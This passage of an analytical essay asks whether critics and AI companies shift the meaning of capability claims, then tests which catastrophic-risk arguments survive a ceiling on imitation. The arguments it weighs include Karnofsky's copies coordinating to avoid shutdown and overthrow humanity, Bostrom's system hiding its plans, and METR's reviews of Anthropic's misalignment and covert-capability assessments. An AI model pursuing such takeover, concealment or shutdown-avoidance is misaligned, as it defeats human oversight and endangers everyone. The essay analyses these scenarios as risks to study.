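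The charge would be fair if Tsvi had drawn his line after seeing the results. But when Demski asked for concrete predictions, he repeated three that he had already published. He thought that in the next few years, language models probably wouldn't

- come up, on their own, with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians,
- do insightful science on their own, or
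- perform as well as current models with 300 times less training data.

He added that perhaps he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. This makes the prediction safer, but he announced the change himself and explained what he had meant.

In the comments, a reader brought up AlphaEvolve's new solutions to mathematical problems. Tsvi asked whether any of them had come from more than working through algebra. Demski said it was obvious to him that they wouldn't meet Tsvi's standard. Since an opponent could predict this, Tsvi probably wasn't making up the standard as he went along.

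Another reader, citing two of Erdős's problems, later asked Tsvi whether models' solutions to unsolved mathematical problems had changed his mind. "Very little / hard to evaluate," he answered. He said that inventing a concept mathematicians find interesting is a much narrower achievement than proving something new. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and using them in further theories, but he said even this might not be much of a step toward general intelligence.

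The answer fits the criterion he had published, and the two Erdős problems were minor compared with what models proved later in 2026. But the last remark is a weakness, because it leaves him free to discount a result that meets his own standard. "Insightful science" is also too vague to settle disputes about what qualifies. Someone in a related discussion suggested a more precise test, which is to remove every mention of angular momentum from the training text and then see whether the model can answer questions about it after a few examples.

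More proofs alone won't settle the matter, because Tsvi's standard is whether mathematicians find concepts in such proofs that they go on to use. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP≠VNP, long regarded as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. In October he had no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 results once they understood them. If they do, that will be strong evidence against Tsvi's first prediction.

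Despite his doubts about language models, Tsvi wants AGI banned. His main argument is that people should also prepare for AGI taking longer than ten years. His essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI by its very large effects on the world, such as killing everyone. This definition suits his purpose, but no exam or proof could show in advance that a system meets it.

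Demski corrected himself in the same debate. He had argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. Tsvi pointed out that it wouldn't be odd, since the training data comes mostly from people. Demski agreed that this invalidated his argument as written, and replaced it with one about reinforcement learning, in which tests can measure performance far above human level. The two also disagreed about whether current models should be called "AGI", so Demski accepted Tsvi's neutral label, "LP25" (short for "learning programs in 2025").

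### Chollet's tests

The ARC tests have changed in a different way. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and designed puzzles to measure it. He and his colleagues have since released two harder versions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments.

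| Version | What the system faces | Early AI score | Later AI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Visual puzzles | About 5% | About 80% (late 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Puzzles that combine several rules | 24% (winning entry, 2025) | 91% (winning entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games with no stated rules or goal | Under 1% (spring 2026) | 62.7% to 100%, depending on the model and software |

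gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, defends the series with an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. When observations contradict a theory, its supporters can change it in a way that predicts something new, or just explain the problem away. Astronomers who found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and an observer then found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centered universe kept adding circles to the planets' paths, which fitted the old data and predicted nothing new. In this comparison, each ARC test is like the calculation for Neptune, because it sets out in advance what a system would have to do.

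The defense is largely right, because the idea being measured has stayed the same and the organizers publish the scores when models succeed. When the post appeared, the best models it listed scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that in December GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with special software, while the best competition entry scored 72.56%.

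The main dispute has been over the software. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the official setup discarded the model's earlier reasoning. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's setup. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits Astra's later 99.9% to the setup and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. The organizers published both of Astra's scores, so readers can choose the comparison that matters to them. Quoting only one of the scores as the model's ability would be a fault.

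A series of tests can't establish how important the remaining gap is. ARC-AGI-2 came out within months of a model reaching 80% on the first version, and a new test is only useful if current models do badly on it. Each version is therefore good evidence that a gap exists, but weak evidence for the general claim that AI isn't intelligent.

### What AI companies mean by "PhD-level"

AI companies change the meaning of their claims too. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared it to a PhD-level expert. Read modestly, such a claim means that a model answers difficult science questions as well as people with doctorates do, and by then there was good evidence for that. Read boldly, it means that the model can do their work. A doctorate usually takes years of original research, and exam questions don't measure the ability to do that.

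A company that advertises the second and offers evidence for the first is equivocating on "PhD-level". Litt told Be Giant that claims about the models were "dramatically overhyped" around the time of his bet, but that many have since come true. That progress doesn't excuse the equivocation, because the proofs of 2026 aren't evidence about the models companies were selling in 2025.

The word "solved" caused similar trouble. In October 2025 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main archive of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions other people had already published. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) reports that the executive who made the claim deleted his post. Deleting the post was better than repeating the claim, but a public correction would also have reached people who had already read it.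 In May, Bloom put his name to a paper verifying that the model's unit distance disproof was a real solution.

The meaning of "AGI" can affect contracts as well as reputations. Scientific American reports that under an October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, and Microsoft has rights through 2032 to models built after that point. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. But OpenAI's Astra announcement highlighted the 99.9% score on puzzle games, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of such work. The charter's definition hadn't changed, but a score on puzzle games is weak evidence of whether a model meets it.

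### How the warnings changed

Older warnings about AI were often about one system far more intelligent than any person. Some newer ones, such as Holden Karnofsky's, are about large numbers of systems at roughly human level. A critic could call this a motte and bailey, in which superintelligence is the frightening claim and large numbers of human-level systems are the defensible one.

Bostrom described collective superintelligence in 2014, so nobody invented the argument from numbers to rescue a failed prediction. Most people who stress numbers are also not the ones who stressed a single superior mind.

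Sempere (2023), in *my highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, objects to people who treat catastrophe as all but certain, but admits that he is largely reacting to a worldview from 2016 to 2019 "which nobody might hold now." If nobody does, his objections don't apply to the current arguments. But anyone who has given up that view should say so and reconsider how likely a catastrophe is. An argument from human-level copies needs its own premises and may not justify the same confidence.

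People who warn of risk have also changed what they mean by "long timelines", or forecasts that advanced AI is a long way off. *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* recalls a debate in which the people urging preparation thought AI might arrive within a couple of decades, and their opponents thought it wouldn't. Twenty years now often counts as a long timeline. One forum user objected that this makes a radical position sound like the consensus. Another replied that the forecasters he respected expected AI in anything from 2 to 40 years, so 20 was long by comparison. Either usage is fine if the speaker gives the number. But telling the public that "even people with long timelines" are worried is equivocation if the speaker means twenty years and listeners will think of a century.

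### Which changes are which

| Change | Kind | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Litt, from "not by 2030" to "a small sliver of mathematics" | Honest revision | He conceded the bet before he had to |
| Tsvi, from 300 times less data to 1,000 or more | Honest revision | He announced the change himself |
| ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3 | Honest revision | Each version states its target, and the organizers publish successes |
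| From "internet authors" to "Einstein" | Mostly different people | No known critic made the whole series of claims |
| From one superintelligence to many human-level copies | Mostly different people | Bostrom described both in 2014 |
| From "PhD-level" answers to "PhD-level" work | Equivocation | The same phrase covers both, with evidence only for the first |
| From finding published solutions to "solving" open problems | Equivocation | The claim was false in the sense that readers would assume |

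Wyeth, Zahavy and Sutton aren't responsible for what anonymous people said in 2022, or for each other's claims. It is a fault when one person uses their standards one after another to defend the same reassuring conclusion. The argument that models can't help anyone make a nerve agent because they can't match an expert chemist was at least relevant while its premise was true. It becomes irrelevant if the premise changes to "models can't do what Einstein did", because chemists without Einstein's ability have made nerve agents.

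## Which meaning the arguments about catastrophic risk depend on

Step 4 of the imitation-ceiling objection is that a catastrophe would require AI above human level. But some arguments for catastrophic risk involve much less capable AI than others. A model only as good as a competent virologist might give a terrorist enough help, whereas a single system would have to outwit everybody alive to take over the world. Whether step 4 is true therefore depends on the depth, breadth, speed and number of copies that each argument requires.

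Step 4 is only about ability. A model that could cause a catastrophe won't cause one unless somebody uses it that way or it pursues a harmful goal of its own, and many people reject the risk arguments because they doubt either will happen. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitators is a doubt of this kind, because it relies on how closely imitators resemble people. These doubts may be justified, but a ceiling on ability wouldn't strengthen them.

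### Expert help for a novice

The misuse argument requires the least capability from AI. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reasons that mass killing takes both ability and motive, and that few people have both. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. Most people who want to kill many strangers lack the skill and discipline. He worries that a model could guide them through the process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps people fix a computer they don't understand.

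Suppose 30,000 people have the skills for such an attack, and one in ten million of them would ever carry it out. The expected number of attackers is 0.003. If a model gave the same skills to 300 million people who were equally unlikely to attack, the expected number would be 30, even though the model hadn't surpassed any virologist.

This argument requires a model with the depth of a competent practitioner in one narrow field. The model can work at the speed of a conversation, and each attacker needs only one copy.

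Developers' safety frameworks set their thresholds in a similar way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold at meaningful help that lets a novice with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat. The threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Neither requires the model to be better than an expert. OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also has a separate threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

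Models may have been near the lower threshold for some time. Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The company therefore released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including programs called classifiers that detect and block dangerous output. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers.

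A common objection is that all the necessary information is already on the internet. Amodei replies that certain key steps and much of the practical know-how are not. His reply gives some support to the imitation-ceiling objection, because a model can't copy what nobody has written down. Laboratory skill is often unwritten, so a model might know the theory as well as any virologist and still give poor guidance in the lab. But this limit comes from gaps in the text, and people can test directly how much a model helps novices.

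Amodei thinks the best objection is about motive. A project that takes months might require more patience than most disturbed people have, and a biological attack could easily infect the attacker. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once many people are able to carry one out, but points out that the motive only has to arise once. His point seems right, although it makes the size of the risk very hard to estimate.

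### Takeover by numbers

The best-known argument from numbers is Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky wrote for his blog in 2022. He thinks AI could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people. His argument has five premises:

1. Somebody builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a human working remotely from a computer could do.
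2. Training this AI takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trained it can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, so their number could grow into the billions.
4. The copies coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity.
5. A population of that size with human skills could find some way to avoid shutdown and gather enough resources to win.

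Karnofsky assumes premise 4 for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to other posts. He concludes that such a population could defeat everyone else if it tried.

The estimate of several hundred million copies comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, on how much computing human-level AI might need. Karnofsky assumes that the system arrives around 2036, takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations to train, and needs $10^{14}$ operations per second to run:

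$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, which is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The number of copies depends heavily on the size of the training run. The table changes only that size and keeps Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy.

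| Training run | Operations | Copies it could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption | $10^{30}$ | About 300 million |
| Steinhardt's assumption for 2030 | $10^{28}$ | About 3 million |
| Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | About 160,000 |

If human-level AI takes less computing to train, its developer can run fewer copies at first on the hardware used to train it. At 2021 prices, Karnofsky's training run would have cost about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices have fallen since, but a developer might reach human level with a much smaller run and so start with far fewer copies.

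There are other reasons to doubt the number. The United States and China would probably compete fiercely for the chips, and a government might want to use the copies for drones or surveillance instead of research. The copies would also be hard to manage, just as a company that suddenly received a million new employees would need job descriptions and a chain of command before most of them could do anything useful. New products also need factories, trials and regulators' approval, so hundreds of millions of copies might not find productive work within a year.

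But the conclusion doesn't require hundreds of millions of copies. Coups have succeeded with a few thousand soldiers because they were in the right place. Far fewer copies might be enough if people had already put them in charge of weapons, power grids or other companies' computers. The argument then depends less on the number of copies than on how much control people give to AI, which is harder to calculate.

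The argument also uses "human" in two senses. Premise 1 describes what "a human" could do, but Karnofsky later gives the copies skills comparable to those of "unusually highly paid humans", such as scientists, software engineers and financial traders. If "a human" meant the median adult, 300 million copies would make an enormous workforce but would struggle to design weapons or break into secure computers. The argument is easy to fix, because an AI that can do every remote job can do the experts' jobs too. The argument therefore requires AI with expert skill in many fields, ordinary human speed, and a large number of copies.

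Coordination is the weakest part. Groups of agents still have trouble working together over long periods, and copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a trick that stopped one copy might stop them all. Karnofsky considers the objection that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. He replies that this won't help if the AIs are willing to side with each other against people, which is true but repeats premise 4. Copies of one model might cooperate easily, but it is much less clear that models from competing companies would.

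### Millions of fast experts

Amodei also imagines AI in large numbers, but his AI is faster and more capable too. He defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such people appeared somewhere around 2027.

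Since depth, breadth, speed and numbers are all high in this picture, it doesn't show which of them the danger depends on. Suppose the copies were only as good as competent professionals. Fifty million of them working at ten times human speed would do 500 million years of human work a year, over ten times as much as Germany's labor force. The adviser would have less reason to fear weapons nobody has thought of, but would still have to worry about cyberattacks and a rival's industry growing much faster than anyone else's.

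One of the dangers Amodei fears would require even less depth from AI. He points out that autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people often refuse to go beyond a certain level of cruelty. AI could remove that limit. He imagines a system that reads all of a country's electronic messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government.

Much surveillance work requires only ordinary reading ability. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time employees in a country of 16 million people. At the same ratio, a country of 1.4 billion would need about eight million. A model as good as a typical literate adult could do much of their reading, and its copies wouldn't defect or feel sorry for anyone. If a dictatorship used such a system to make itself permanent and spread across the world, most of humanity would lose control over its future. Spreading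 across the world would probably take much more than surveillance, but this is the only argument here that could partly hold even if AI could not surpass the typical person.

### AI that does AI research

Even if imitation has a ceiling, models below it could help build systems that don't have one. Suppose a language model can never do AI research better than a good human researcher. A company could still run many fast copies of it and have them work on new ways of training AI. The copies might develop systems that learn mainly by trial and error, like the ones Silver and Sutton expect to surpass people. Those systems wouldn't be imitators, so the ceiling wouldn't apply to them.

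This argument requires AI with expert depth in one field, and it is stronger if the AI is also fast and can be copied. Unlike Karnofsky's argument, it doesn't require the copies to have harmful goals, because they could do exactly what the company asks and still produce a dangerous successor.

There is already evidence that AI speeds up AI research. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

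The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. So outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

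Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but wasn't part of this project. Suppose progress used to come equally from larger training runs and from better methods, with each adding one unit a year. If training runs still add one unit, better methods have to add three to bring the total from two units to four. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. If the two are equally important, a simple model gives the rate of new methods as

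$$R \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With the same computing power for experiments, tripling $R$ requires nine times as much research work. Cotra's own range is about four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold gain Anthropic staff have informally reported.

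She compares the effect to giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes in the outside world. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and wait for each other. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. Speed therefore seems to matter more to this argument than the number of copies.

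The same formula shows why progress might slow. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, a hundredfold increase in research work makes new methods arrive only ten times as fast. Experiments that take a fixed amount of time could slow progress further. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Choosing which research to pursue is a different kind of task, and AI might speed it up less.

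Anthropic's threshold for this risk doesn't mention human level. According to Cotra, the company's July 2026 policy sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

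In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and relied instead on other signs that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating all of it. This argument therefore doesn't require a model to match researchers at every part of their job.

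Faster research would lead to catastrophe only if something went wrong with the systems it produces, and those systems might stop improving sooner than people expect. Mowshowitz, who thinks the situation is grim, allows that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the labs could choose to stop. But a ceiling on imitation is not a reason to expect any of these.

### One system with a decisive advantage

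Step 4 fits Bostrom's 2014 scenario best. In *Superintelligence*, he considers whether one system could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In his scenario, the system first becomes very good at improving itself, then uses its greater intelligence to gain other abilities. According to the Cold Takes post's summary, these include hacking computers across the world, manipulating people, making money quickly and developing weapons that could overpower human armies. The system also hides its plans until people can no longer stop it.

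This scenario needs depth far beyond the best humans in several fields, because the system has to defeat everyone at once. A system that only equaled the best strategist and the best hacker would face many people almost as good, with armies and police on their side. Breadth and speed help, but in principle one copy is enough.

A ceiling at the level of the best person would therefore block the direct route to Bostrom's scenario, but it would not stop human-level imitators from automating research and building a successor of a different kind. Anyone who uses the ceiling to dismiss that scenario also has to explain why imitators wouldn't build such a successor.

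### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith requires less depth than Bostrom but more than Karnofsky. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that give people significant power today. His examples include scientific research, military strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion. The systems must also be able to make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people.

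Joe Carlsmith's argument requires AI to outperform the best humans at only some of the tasks that confer power, so a system that hacked better than anyone alive but wrote mediocre novels could qualify. The first of his six premises is that it will be feasible to build such systems by 2070. He multiplied his probabilities for all six and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by that year, an estimate he later raised to over 10%.

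If no model could exceed the best person in depth, Carlsmith's argument would seem to fail at its first premise, unless "outperform" also covers speed. Suppose the best hacker alive finds one serious flaw in a piece of software each week, and a model finds one of the same kind every hour. They are equal in depth, but a bank trying to repair its systems in time would say that the model outperforms the hacker. By that standard, even a model at the ceiling could meet Carlsmith's definition.

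His other conditions don't concern the ceiling. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a similar point about AGI. He objects to defining it as "human-level AI" because the phrase doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. He proposes defining it instead as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A mediocre model with a bank account and no supervisor has more autonomy than a brilliant one that only answers questions. In the imitation-ceiling objection, "human level" refers only to the model's ability.

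### Whether intelligence brings power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how much greater intelligence would achieve. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but far more power, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. A very intelligent system would likewise have only as much power as its tools and access gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use technology, including AI, rather than with unaided people.

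"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both abilities would matter in Bostrom's scenario, where the system must plan ahead and manipulate people. The paper also predicts that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organizations are slow to change how they work.

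This objection works well against the idea that a brilliant but isolated AI would soon rule the world, but less well against the other arguments. Karnofsky's copies would acquire money, hardware and human allies, which are the things Narayanan and Kapoor say power depends on. Adoption has also been quick in AI research, where the company that builds a model can use it in its own laboratory the same day, without waiting for customers or regulators.

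The distinction also counts against step 4. People at human level built nuclear weapons because they had laboratories, factories and government funding. If power comes mostly from tools and institutions, a model doesn't have to be above human level to be dangerous, so keeping AI at human level would be weak protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit what AI systems can do without supervision and make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

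### Low risk because of limited ability

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July, catastrophic harm from its models pursuing harmful goals was unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims. METR's claim resembles the imitation-ceiling objection but is much narrower.

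They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" in the same report.

The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. A model can be bad at this and still be extraordinary at algebra, and a Claude model did disprove the Jacobian conjecture that July. Like the risk arguments, Anthropic's reassurance depends on particular abilities rather than on whether a model is generally above or below human level.

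It also applies only to particular models at a particular time. Jurkovic and colleagues don't say that anything will limit later models' capabilities. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly produce something much more powerful. A real ceiling would reduce that uncertainty, but only if it applied to the systems that AI helps to build.

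### Which arguments would survive a ceiling

Even if every model trained on human text had a ceiling on its depth, imitation wouldn't limit its breadth, speed or number of copies. Systems that learn in other ways wouldn't have that ceiling. The claim can't be extended to all AI, because chess and Go programs surpassed people at those games years ago.

The table shows how a ceiling at the level of the typical person, the expert or the best person would affect each argument. "Survives" means only that the ceiling wouldn't defeat the argument, which could still be wrong for other reasons.

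| Argument | Typical person | Expert | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of known weapons | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Misuse to create new weapons | Fails | Probably fails | May survive |
| Permanent dictatorship through mass surveillance | Partly survives | Survives | Survives |
| Karnofsky's takeover by numbers | Probably fails | Survives | Survives |
| Amodei's country of geniuses | Fails | Survives in a weaker form | Survives almost unchanged |
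| Automated AI research | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Carlsmith's power-seeking systems | Fails | Survives only if speed or numbers count as outperforming people | Survives only if speed or numbers count as outperforming people |
| Bostrom's single dominant system | Fails | Survives only through automated research | Survives only through automated research |
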